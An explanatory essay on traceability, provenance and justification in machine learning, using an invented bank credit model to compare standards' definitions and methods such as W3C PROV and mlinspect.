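# Traceable and Justifiable Machine Learning: What It Requires and How It Relates to Explainability

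## Four questions about one automated decision

Machine learning is a way of building software by having a computer adjust many numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples, instead of having a programmer write the rules. The result is a model, a function that takes facts about a new case and returns a prediction. Banks, hospitals and employers act on such predictions, and the people affected may want to know where a prediction came from and whether it was acceptable. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a model or an output back to the data, steps and people behind it. Justification means reasons and evidence that a decision, or the way a model was built, meets a stated standard. Both are close to explainability, which concerns how or why a model produced an output, and the usage of these terms is not settled. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*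 (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) treats traceability as distinct from explainability, whereas *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) counts explainability among the things that contribute to traceability.

The law already demands some of this in consumer credit. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a list of "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue from the regulation and its purposes that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. The Indian central bank's Fair Practices Code similarly obliges lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing (discussed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

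This example and its figures are invented. A bank has files on 100,000 past loans, 8,000 of which ended in default. Its engineers use the files to train a small neural network that estimates the probability of default from 20 facts about an application, such as income, existing debts and the length of the loan. The bank refuses every application with an estimate above 0.25. Maria applies for a five-year loan, and the network's estimate is 0.31, so the bank turns her down.

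Maria could ask which data, code and people produced this model and this output. That is a question of traceability, and the short answer is that the credit-risk team trained version 7 of the model in March on 80,000 of the bank's past loans. She could ask for an explanation of what in her application and in the model led to the refusal. It was mainly the five-year term, which raised her estimate more than anything else she entered. She could also ask whether the refusal and the way the bank built the model were acceptable. The bank must justify both by a standard, in this case its written policy, which permits refusal above 0.25 and sets tests that the model passed. Finally, a regulator might ask whether anybody outside the bank can check these answers. That is a question of auditability, and the regulator can check them if the bank hands over its records and lets the regulator run the model.

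A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote for a case in a public credit dataset. The letter gives the estimated risk as 70% against a threshold of 25%, names the length of the loan as the strongest factor, and suggests a term closer to 18 months. Its values, directions and rankings scored 100% for accuracy. An applicant could receive a letter this accurate and still not know whose loans the model was trained on, or why 25% is a sensible threshold.

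### From loan files to a refusal

Engineers call the ordered steps from raw data to a deployed model and its outputs a pipeline. The bank's pipeline begins with collection, when staff pull the 100,000 files from branch systems and the website. The data is already incomplete at this step, because the bank has no repayment outcomes for applicants it turned away.

The next step is labelling, in which somebody attaches to each example the answer that the model should give. The bank writes 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid, and has to decide how many missed payments make a default. What the label stands for matters. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, trained models on Californian mortgage applications labelled "approved" or "denied". As they note, such a model reproduces past lending decisions, and it does not predict repayment. Labels can also be wrong for one group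 in particular. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and lowered the recorded death risk of women farmers over 65, to mimic deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. The network they trained on those labels estimated this group's odds of death at about a fifth of the odds estimated by a network trained on unbiased labels.

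When staff clean the data, they delete duplicates, fill in missing incomes and convert amounts to one currency. Because each of these steps involves a person's choice, *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) includes the transformations and the people who made them in the record of a dataset's origins, along with its source and collection method.

The engineers then split the loans into 80,000 for training data, which is used to set the network's numbers, and 20,000 for test data, which is used to measure how well it does on loans outside the training data. Zhang and Chu also held out a fifth of their data, using a seeded draw (a seed is a starting number that makes a random draw repeatable). For one of their tasks, hospital readmission, they split by patient, so that nobody's hospital stays fell on both sides. A bank with repeat customers should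 likewise split by customer, or the test will partly measure how well the network fits people whose other loans were in the training data.

Training sets the weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs and intermediate results before adding them up. The bank's network passes 20 inputs through a layer of 64 units and then a layer of 32 to produce a single output. Each unit also adds a constant. Counting these constants, the network has (20 + 1) × 64 + (64 + 1) × 32 + (32 + 1) = 3,457 weights, which start at random values.

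The computer runs a batch of past loans through the network and compares each prediction with its label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss as the gap between the two. If the network predicts a probability p of default, the loss is usually −ln p when the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower repaid. For a loan that defaulted, a prediction of 0.30 gives a loss of −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and a prediction of 0.90 gives about 0.11.

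To reduce the loss, the computer calculates a slope for every weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. For example, if a weight in the last layer multiplies an intermediate value of 0.5, its slope for this loan is (0.30 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.35. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss, and with a step size of 0.1 the computer raises it by 0.035. That change alone would move the prediction from 0.30 to about 0.304. With batches of 100 loans, 50 passes through the training data produce 40,000 such updates, each changing up to 3,457 weights. Nobody chose the resulting values, and the only reason for each change was that it reduced the loss on the current batch. The computer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

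To evaluate a checkpoint, the bank runs it on the 20,000 test loans. Suppose its decisions are wrong on 7% of them. That is only slightly better than approving everybody, which would be wrong on about 8%. A low error rate also doesn't settle what happens to any one person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that two networks differing only in their random seed disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. By that rule, a second training run at the bank would reverse roughly 1,400 of the 20,000 decisions, possibly including Maria's, without being any better or worse overall. This is a problem for justification because, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out, an outcome is hard to defend on substantive grounds when it depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution happened to deploy.

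At release the engineers pick one checkpoint, fix the threshold at 0.25 and copy the file to the bank's servers. They also record the file's content hash, a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from the file. Chen and colleagues rely on the fact that changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different fingerprint. If the hash from March matches the hash of the file on the server today, the bank can be confident that the weights are the same. In their own experiments, Zhang and Chu checked the hash of every array of weights and inputs before each run.

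In the last step, the server computes Maria's score and compares it with the threshold. An unchanged file nearly always gives the same result, but there are exceptions. Zhang and Chu had a language model make 204,204 yes-or-no predictions from census, mortgage and hospital records, then repeated the run with the same weights but coarser rounding in the graphics processor. This flipped 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only about 38% of the affected decisions were common to both. A decision can flip only if the rounding error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change the decision for Maria, whose score is 0.31 against a threshold of 0.25, but it might for an applicant at 0.2500001.

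### Why code gives reasons and weights do not

Before it had a network, the bank might have used a program with a rule such as this one:

```
if debt_payments > 0.40 * income:
    refuse("debts too high for income")
```

Anyone who can read code sees the condition, the limit and the reason the programmer had in mind. If Maria's debts take up half her income, these two lines are why she got no loan. But written rules can become so complex that users cannot easily follow them, as Beaudouin and colleagues recall of the expert systems of earlier decades. Even so, somebody wrote each rule for a purpose, and a patient reader can recover that purpose. Neural networks, according to the same survey, create their own internal rules from data.

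Compiled software, like a network's weights, is just numbers, so being numeric does not by itself explain the difficulty. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* makes this comparison and finds the difference in the history, since a compiled program comes from source text that a person wrote. Networks can also have such a history. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) recounts that McCulloch and Pitts set every connection of their small networks by hand to compute logical functions, and that those weights could be interpreted.

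*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without training the network. Two language models then translated the weights into Python code without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states compared. Trained networks were harder to interpret. From the weights of one that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra recovered the three-by-three grid of holes but mistook the action that whacks the mole for one the player avoids. The study lasted three days and had few runs per task, so its exact figures are weak evidence, but the contrast between the two kinds of network is large. The language models also did poorly in *Mixed Signals* (2026), which used networks trained on recordings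 of brain and heart activity. The best model named the task correctly 33% of the time, compared with 29% for control networks that had never been trained on any task.

A single weight has no fixed meaning. In a network whose units use the common tanh function, reordering the units of a layer, or reversing the signs of all the weights going into and out of a unit, leaves the outputs unchanged. One layer of 16 units therefore has 16! × 2¹⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, arrangements of the weights that all compute the same thing. Each distinct arrangement would have its own content hash, so a hash identifies the file rather than the network's behaviour. Nor can anyone look up "the weight for income" in the bank's network, because income enters through 64 weights whose effects mix in the layers above.

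Reading a network's weights gets harder as the network grows. Liu and Yang planted a known relationship in simulated patient data, trained networks on the data and asked Astra to find the relationship from the weights alone. It succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, the size of the invented bank's network, it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one run of three. Once the researchers let it calculate, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did as well without the weights, when it could only feed in inputs and look at the predictions. The relationships were simple and the data artificial, and a bank's model may contain messier relationships. Even so, the result suggests that experimenting on a trained network is the main way to learn what it does.

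Writing models by hand isn't practical for many tasks because nobody knows the rules. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts were about 50% accurate. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82% accuracy, and training a network of the same shape as Astra's gave 96.7%.

So the bank writing to Maria cannot copy its reasons out of the model, as it could with the old program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same problem for a lender whose model consists of several hundred decision trees. The lender could explain a refusal in three different ways: by naming the feature that mattered most in a simplified local copy of the model, by naming the change to the application that would have reversed the decision, or by sending a sentence that a loan officer wrote afterwards. There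 is no single agreed test for choosing between them. Shanklin and colleagues show that published measures of whether an explanation matches the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

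## What traceability means for a learned model

The bank can keep records of how it built its network even if the weights aren't readable. Food companies keep similar records. When a product makes people ill, they use the records to trace it to its source and recall whatever else came from there. The FHWA, the US government's highway agency, uses this example to introduce traceability to engineers. Standards bodies, governments and researchers have all defined traceability for software or for AI, but their definitions differ, so a bank could satisfy one and fail another.

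### Definitions in standards and policy

The broadest definition comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the international standard for software life cycles, which defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical ..." (quoted in Azarang, 2026, *From Traceability to Justifiability*). The definition applies especially to entities where one precedes the other, and the standard's examples are requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks. By this definition, the bank has some traceability if it can link version 7 of its network to a dataset, and more if it can also link the dataset to the branch systems. The definition doesn't specify which links matter. Azarang also quotes a stricter definition from a technical report on configuration management, in which traceability is the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes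 its reason for existing". A dated list of files would provide some traceability in the first sense but hardly any in the second.

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that developers document a system's decisions and the datasets and processes behind them, including how people gathered and labelled the data. The guidelines came with a pilot checklist for developers to record whether they have measures to ensure traceability. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the checklist's warning that completing it is not evidence of legal compliance. Colantonio's reference entry *Traceability* draws on the revised checklist of 2020 and defines the term as complete and clear documentation of the data, processes, artefacts and actors over a model's whole life. An artefact is any stored product of the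 work, such as a dataset version or a test report. Naming the actors lets a reviewer know whom to question.

The US Defense Department's traceability principle calls for technical experts to understand AI systems, as well as for documentation. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, recommended in its *AI Principles* of October 2019 that these experts should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" of the department's AI. That understanding includes auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The wording the department adopted, reproduced in StratML (a collection of official strategy documents), covers deployment as well as development. Records that none of the department's experts could follow would not satisfy the principle. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown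 University, argues that "traceable" is one of only two principles unique to the department's mission. Yet the Board chose the word to match the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These claims can both be true if the word is common but the demand for understanding is unusual.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets the most demanding standard. It defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. Under this definition, the records must also connect to the goals of governance, meaning what an organisation or the law requires the system to achieve and respect.

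Purpose matters partly because engineers sometimes model the wrong problem, as Kroll argued in an earlier set of slides, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020). For example, studies have found that more people attend court hearings if the court sends reminders or pays their fares. Suppose a court records only that its model predicts who will miss a hearing. A reviewer can check the predictions, but has no documented reason to ask whether the court needed them. If the court also records that it wants more people to attend, the reviewer can compare the model with a reminder service. The slides divide accountability into accounting for a system through records, holding people responsible for consequences, and fidelity to norms and values. The ISO definition supports the first of these, whereas Kroll wants the same records to support all three.

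### How safety-critical software traces a requirement

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a demanding form of traceability that aviation engineers already practise under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The engineers begin with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. A hypothetical example is that the autopilot must disengage when the pilot pushes hard on the control column.

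They then refine each of these into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to write the code "without further information". For the autopilot, a low-level requirement might set the force in newtons, how long it must last and which variable then changes. During refinement, they also decide on the software's architecture, meaning its components and how they connect. The programmer writes a function and puts the requirement's identifier in a comment above it, which serves as the trace. Other traces link the requirements to the tests that check them.

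Engineers follow these links in both directions. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, cites one of the IEEE software vocabulary's definitions of traceability, which covers documenting paths upward, to what a product derives from, and downward, to what implements it. Going upward, an engineer may find a function that no requirement calls for, which could be useless or do something nobody wanted. Going downward, the engineer may find a requirement with no code, probably because somebody forgot to implement it. A team may write the code before the requirements, provided that the final set is coherent.

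For Aravantinos and Diehl, a trace is meant to ensure that a requirement justifies each piece of code. The comment giving the requirement's identifier contains no argument, but writing it makes an engineer think of one. It does not show that the code meets the requirement, since a programmer can put the right identifier above faulty code. Engineers need tests and reviews to show that.

### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

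A carmaker can write the high-level requirement that its software must recognise pedestrians, but it cannot break this down into low-level requirements precise enough to program. If it could, it would not need a network. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore attribute the difficulty to the tasks people use networks for, rather than to networks themselves.

Low-level requirements and architecture together contain everything a programmer needs to write the code. For a network, the equivalent is everything the training software needs to produce the weights: the training dataset, the network's architecture (its layers and their connections) and what Aravantinos and Diehl call the learning configuration. The configuration includes the loss, the step size, the random seed and the software and hardware versions. It should be complete enough that the three together determine a single trained network.

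| Artefact under DO-178C | Replacement proposed by Aravantinos and Diehl | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements | Nothing |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration | They suffice to produce the weights but do not state what any weight is for |
| Source code | Handwritten code for the network, plus the weights | Training produces the weights |
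| High-level tests | Validation and test data | Nobody can expect the network to pass every case |
| Low-level tests | None | There are no low-level requirements to test |

The replacements also need traces, but the obvious traces are uninformative. Suppose the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban surroundings. Every photograph in the dataset is urban, so they all trace to that requirement, and the trace doesn't explain why any particular photograph was included. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an extra artefact, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each photograph then traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. Defining the parts also reveals disagreements about the requirement, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

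The bank could divide personal loans by length and by the applicant's type of employment. If it found that only 12 of its 80,000 training loans were five-year loans to self-employed people, it would have reason to doubt the network's estimates for such applicants. Aravantinos and Diehl leave open how many examples a part needs.

The remaining gap is between the training material and the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the engineers' decisions, which people can understand. Software could in principle link each weight to the examples that influenced it most, but they reject this because a reviewer who does not know what a weight does will learn little from its link to a photograph. Engineers develop a model by repeatedly changing and measuring it, so each version should link to the previous one, with a reason for the change and the scores of both versions on a single agreed metric.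 The metric should reflect the task. For example, a car's software might be allowed to mistake a car for a pedestrian, but not the reverse. If the engineers change the metric halfway, they have to recheck the whole chain of versions.

Such a chain supports only the claim that each version is better than the last, and even that can be doubtful. Suppose the bank tests two equally good versions on 20,000 loans and they disagree about 1,400 of them. One version is right in each disagreement, so chance alone will typically give one of them a lead of about √(2 × 1,400 / π) ≈ 30 correct decisions. A series of small recorded improvements may therefore be partly luck. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers can also cheat by delivering their last attempt as their first. Requiring teams to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time would make such cheating harder, but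 some designs show no benefit until they have many layers.

The proposal also assumes a dataset that never changes. It does not cover networks that engineers first train on another task, because that earlier training has no connection to the final requirement. This excludes much of current practice, in which developers adapt large pretrained models. The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl print the reviews. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is sound, since a record of what went into training cannot establish how the trained network behaves. Another complained that the main ideas get about half a page each, with no concrete metric and no evaluation. The paper is more useful as an account of what a safety engineer loses with a neural network than as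 a tested method.

### Tracing the process and tracing one output

Everything so far concerns how people made the model, but Maria's refusal needs a trace as well. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The time matters because the bank may have since replaced version 7 or changed the threshold.

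The record of the March training run is the same for everyone version 7 has scored. The trace of Maria's refusal would contain the 20 values the network received, the content hash of the weights, the version of the cleaning code, the score, the threshold and the name of any employee who reviewed the case. If the website lost her income and the cleaning code filled the gap with the average for all applicants, even a perfect training record would not show this mistake, because it happened after training and only to her.

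A trace can also run forward from a decision. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, discusses research on "decision provenance", which follows data across organisations and includes the later effects of a decision. If the bank tells a credit bureau that it refused Maria, and a second lender then charges her more, a trace that stops at the bank's own servers misses that effect.

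Some systems keep learning after release, so they have no fixed version. The Defense Innovation Board accepts that nobody can trace all the data in such a system. It suggests instead automatically testing the system on hypothetical cases throughout its life and storing the answers. A bank that did this every week could find out when the system began to refuse applications like Maria's, but not which new data caused the change. The Board also wants logs of who used a system and for what purpose, to catch uses that its designers never intended. Colantonio counts continuous monitoring of performance as half of traceability, with the record of development as the other half. Monitoring can show that the error rate has climbed from 7% to 9%, but it does not connect any one refusal to its inputs.

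Traces also differ in how finely they divide the material. A coarse trace might record that the bank trained version 7 on version 12 of its dataset. This is easy to record and useful, since engineers often lose track of which dataset produced which network, as Aravantinos and Diehl point out. Suppose the bank discovers that one branch entered monthly incomes as annual ones in version 12. The bank can use the coarse trace to find every affected network, then use the output records to find every applicant those networks scored. But the trace links every output of version 7 to the same 80,000 loans, so it cannot distinguish the reasons for Maria's refusal from the reasons for anyone else's.

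A fine trace follows a single training example. The bank could log which batches contained a particular loan, and so prove that the loan was used in training. The log would not show how much that loan raised or lowered Maria's score. The bank would have to estimate that effect, which is harder because later updates build on whatever the loan changed in the weights.

### Provenance, traceability and justifiability

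Azarang, who studies how software teams release AI systems, distinguishes three levels. Provenance is where a thing came from, and formats such as W3C PROV record it. Traceability is how things relate to one another. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit a step, such as moving a model from testing to release.

If the bank's engineers tested version 6, made one last change and released version 7 based on the old test report, the release would be unjustified because nobody had tested version 7. This would be true even if the provenance of both files were flawless and the traces correctly linked the release to the report on version 6. Azarang describes a comparable failure in a real pipeline, which authorised a release although the field for the tested system's identity was blank in all fourteen evidence records.

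A set of traces becomes a test that a release can fail once an organisation has specified which links must be present and what happens if one is missing. Azarang therefore draws the line too sharply in holding that only justifiability can return the answer "no". In aviation, a function without a requirement is a problem that engineers must resolve, and Azarang acknowledges that "reason for existing" is already the language of justification.

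Azarang's check is also deliberately narrow. It can establish that an approval came after the evidence and covered the right system, but not whether the approver thought about the decision at all. The check also wouldn't help Maria argue that 0.25 is an unreasonable threshold.

People can use good records to defend a bad rule. *Traceability* (Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn, 2022) gives an example from the tea trade, where some sustainability standards forbid even household crops within a certain distance of a river. Many smallholders depend on that land for food. When auditors used paper records, they could overlook a vegetable patch. As audits became more frequent and their records digital, this leniency became nearly impossible, and farmers risked losing their certificates. The companies and the bodies behind the standards defended the outcome by saying that the data and the rules were objective.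 The data may well have been accurate, but that doesn't show that the rule was fair to people growing their own food.

### Traceability as a fallback for explanation

According to the EU guidelines, it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. They suggest that other measures may then be needed, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The guidelines group these measures under "explicability", a word that has several meanings in European and French legal texts, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022).

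Whether traceability seems a natural substitute for explainability depends partly on how the two are related. Beaudouin and colleagues note that the Commission places them side by side under transparency, so one might plausibly make up for a lack of the other. In their own scheme, explainability feeds into traceability, so a trace without an explanation is incomplete.

Whether the fallback works depends on what the explanation was for. A trace can be better for finding a fault. If the cleaning code inserted a made-up income for Maria, a trace would show that the figure was wrong, while an explanation of the model might show only that income counted against her. Similarly, Beaudouin and colleagues describe a crash in which a partly automated car fails to slow for a cyclist. The investigators need a detailed record of how the car reached its decision, whereas the driver needed only a prompt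 warning that the car had not recognised the cyclist.

The fallback does not meet Maria's own needs. She cannot learn from a dataset version and a content hash that a shorter loan would have helped, and they would not satisfy a law that entitles her to the principal reasons for the decision. The engineering decisions that Aravantinos and Diehl want to trace would not help her either, because they explain why the bank preferred version 7 to version 6. The guidelines also require that the system respect fundamental rights, and a complete set of traces is not by itself evidence that it does. Records of the training data might expose biased labels, but somebody has to test the network to learn whether it uses a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

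The best argument for the fallback is that traces keep an explanation possible. To experiment on the network that refused Maria, as Liu and Yang's language model did on their network, an investigator needs version 7 and the values it received. If the bank has deleted them, even a much better method of explanation can't be applied to her case.

### A logged network and an unexplained tree

Two extreme cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, the bank has logged everything about its network, from the branch files and the random seed to the inputs and score of every applicant, but nobody understands how the network arrives at a score. In the second, the bank has replaced the network with a one-page decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "approve" or "refuse". The tree came from a consultant who has since gone out of business, and nobody knows which loans it was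 trained on.

The logged network does very well under the ISO definition and meets the documentary demands of the EU guidelines. Under the Defense Department's principle, the result depends on what counts as "appropriate" understanding. Experts may know exactly how the team trained and tested the network, and which loans it suits, without knowing what its weights compute. That might be enough for sorting loan applications but too little for a weapon. The network fails Kroll's definition unless the bank has also recorded why it wanted the model and can use its records to explain the model's behaviour, which requires more than logs.

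With the tree, anyone can follow Maria's application from question to question and see that she was refused because her loan ran for more than 48 months and her debts exceeded 40% of her income. Beaudouin and colleagues give the factors that contributed to a decision as an example of what traceability should locate. By that measure, the tree is fully traceable for each output, and the logged network is not. The tree does badly under the other definitions. It has no links to any earlier artefact and none of the documents on data collection and labelling that the EU guidelines call for. The Defense Department's principle also expressly includes data sources. Kroll's definition requires an account of how people created the tree, which nobody can give.

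The missing history matters in practice, even though every rule is readable. The 48-month limit might reflect defaults in another country, or the habits of loan officers whose past refusals served as labels. The bank can't rely on testing the tree on its own past loans, because it has no record of whether the consultant trained the tree on some of them, which would make the result look better than it should. It would need to test the tree on loans made after the consultant delivered it, and wait to see who repaid.

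## What must be recorded about data, code and training

The consultant's tree was untraceable because nobody had recorded how it was built. To avoid the same problem with its network, the bank has to record each step as it happens, in a form that a computer can search. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines a general format for such records. It can describe the history of anything that people or machines produce, such as a painting, a car or a neural network.

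### The loan model as a graph

PROV describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program. The relation `used` connects an activity to an entity it drew on, `wasGeneratedBy` connects an entity to the activity that produced it, and `wasDerivedFrom` connects an entity to an earlier one that affected it.

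An entity must have fixed aspects, so in one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car after somebody drives it to Cambridge. The bank's loan table changes every day, so each saved version, identified by its content hash, should be recorded as an entity, rather than the table as a whole.

Daniel, another invented applicant, asks the bank for a loan and version 7 of the network scores him. This is the history of his score in W3C's notation, slightly simplified:

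```
used(prepare_loans, loan_files)
used(prepare_loans, cleaning_code_v3)
wasGeneratedBy(training_loans, prepare_loans)
wasGeneratedBy(test_loans, prepare_loans)

used(train_march, training_loans)
wasGeneratedBy(network_v7, train_march)
wasAssociatedWith(train_march, credit_risk_team)

used(test_march, network_v7)
used(test_march, test_loans)
wasGeneratedBy(test_report, test_march)

used(prepare_application, daniel_form)
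used(prepare_application, cleaning_code_v3)
wasGeneratedBy(daniel_inputs, prepare_application)

used(score_daniel, daniel_inputs)
used(score_daniel, network_v7)
wasGeneratedBy(daniel_score, score_daniel)

wasDerivedFrom(network_v7, training_loans)
wasDerivedFrom(daniel_score, daniel_inputs)
```

A computer can log the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines automatically by tracking which files a program reads and writes. Derivation is harder to log, because a program can read a file that has no effect on its output. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the training script might open a file of branch addresses and discard them before training begins. W3C does not specify how to establish that one entity influenced another, so each `wasDerivedFrom` line is a claim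 by whoever wrote the record.

The graph also records responsibility. If an engineer started the March run on the team's instructions, the relation `actedOnBehalfOf` records the delegation, and the team keeps some of the responsibility. The bank can also record the history of the record itself by naming a set of these lines, which W3C calls a bundle, and treating it as an entity with an author and a date. A regulator who received different accounts of the March run from the engineers and from the company that rented them the computers could then see who wrote each account and when, but not which was true.

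### Searching backward and forward

Daniel earns 3,200 a month and types "3.200", because people in his country separate thousands with a point. The cleaning code reads this as 3.2. The network estimates his probability of default at 0.58, and the bank refuses him. When he complains, an engineer searches backward from `daniel_score`.

The search first finds the activity that generated the score, then everything that activity used, and repeats this for each entity it finds. One branch leads through Daniel's inputs to `prepare_application` and the form. Another leads through the network to the training run, the training loans and `prepare_loans`. The search ends at entities with no recorded origin, such as the form and the loan files. It leaves out the test in March, which did not contribute to the score. The engineer has four activities to check, and compares what went into each with what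 came out. In `prepare_application`, "3.200" went in and 3.2 came out. The graph narrowed down where to look, but the engineer could find the fault only because the bank had kept the contents of the files as well as their names.

The cleaning code also prepared the past loans, so the engineer should search forward from `cleaning_code_v3`. This search reaches the inputs of every other applicant, the training loans, the network and the test report. If past borrowers wrote their incomes as Daniel did, the network learned from wrong figures. The bank's test might not have revealed this, because the 20,000 test loans would contain the same mistake.

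Engineers have run such searches on real systems. *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) describes one for oil and gas exploration, in which a user traces a learned model back to the raw seismic file, and then to the oil field and basin the file came from. The system can also record which computers ran the work, the job number, and when each step began and ended. Such details can affect an output, as in Zhang and Chu's experiment with rounding.

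Suppose a past borrower has her record, loan 48,213, removed, and the bank has to find the affected models. The graph above treats the loan files as a single entity, so it cannot show whether her loan went into the training data or the test data. The bank needs a more detailed record that tracks individual rows. If her loan was in the training data, the forward search leads to version 7, any later version that started from version 7's weights, and every score these networks produced. If it was in the test data, the weights do not derive from it, but the test report does, and the engineers' choice of checkpoint might too. In both cases, the search lists what to review but does not estimate how much her loan changed anyone's score.

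### Documents, logs and instrumented code

The oldest way to create these records is to write them by hand. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which cover why people assembled a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for and who maintains it. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which report a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. Such documents can hold facts that no program could extract from the files, such as why the bank treats three missed payments as a default. But they are little help to Daniel, because they describe a dataset or model as a whole and do not track individual rows.

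Datasheets are also hard to combine. Mahari, Chen and colleagues point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that developers may train one model on hundreds of datasets. Few datasets have a thorough datasheet, and even if all of them did, someone would have to turn hundreds of documents into one usable account. They propose a Data Provenance Card instead, a structured file that software generates from links, licences, sources and other details. Developers can search and combine these files, much like bibliographies. However, the standard fields leave little room for the reasoning that a good datasheet contains.

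Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and ModelDB, save the settings and results of training runs. Engineers normally add lines to their scripts to specify what to save. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter objected that trackers captured only basic information and that data scientists under time pressure would not add the logging. Some of the work has since become automatic. For example, MLflow2PROV, cited in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), extracts provenance from machine learning experiments. But according to *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025), existing systems commonly identify only the datasets and the transformations. From such a record, the engineer would learn that cleaning code ran on Daniel's application,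 but not what it did to his income.

Grafberger and colleagues instead extract the record from the pipeline's own code. Their library, mlinspect, works on Python scripts that use pandas, a library for handling tables, and scikit-learn, a library for machine learning. It starts from the syntax tree that Python builds when it parses a script, and links each variable's definition to its uses. It wraps the script's function calls in code that captures their inputs and outputs. The script then runs once, while mlinspect identifies each function and translates the ones it supports into general operations. For example, the pandas function `merge` becomes a join, which matches the rows of two tables. The result is a dataflow graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the data passing between them.

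mlinspect follows a single loan by giving each row an identifier when it enters the pipeline and passing the identifier along. Some operations drop or rearrange rows, so the library adds a hidden column of identifiers beforehand and removes it afterwards. A row made by joining two tables carries the identifiers of both original rows.

The library can also detect unintended changes to the data. Suppose the bank joins its loan files to a credit bureau's records, and the bureau has no record of many self-employed borrowers. The join drops those borrowers, and the self-employed share of the data falls from 9% to 4%. If the script has already deleted the employment-type column, an engineer looking at the final table would not notice. mlinspect can attach the employment type to each row before the deletion and carry it forward, so it can compare the shares before and after every operation and report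 the fall. In tests on tables of up to a million rows, the extra running time mostly grew in proportion to the number of rows.

The 2021 prototype did not support custom functions, branches or loops. Its developers cite an analysis of several million data science notebooks, in which over 80% of the code had little or no branching or looping. This suggests the limitation matters little for most notebook code, but a bank's production system could easily contain more custom code.

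The row-level record also has gaps. When the pipeline removes duplicates, mlinspect keeps only one possible source for the surviving row, because tracking them all would be too slow. If the bank held two copies of loan 48,213 and mlinspect kept only one as the source, a forward search from the other would find nothing. The record is also incomplete when the cleaning code fills a missing income with the average of all incomes, because the row keeps its own identifier but gains none from the loans used to compute the average.

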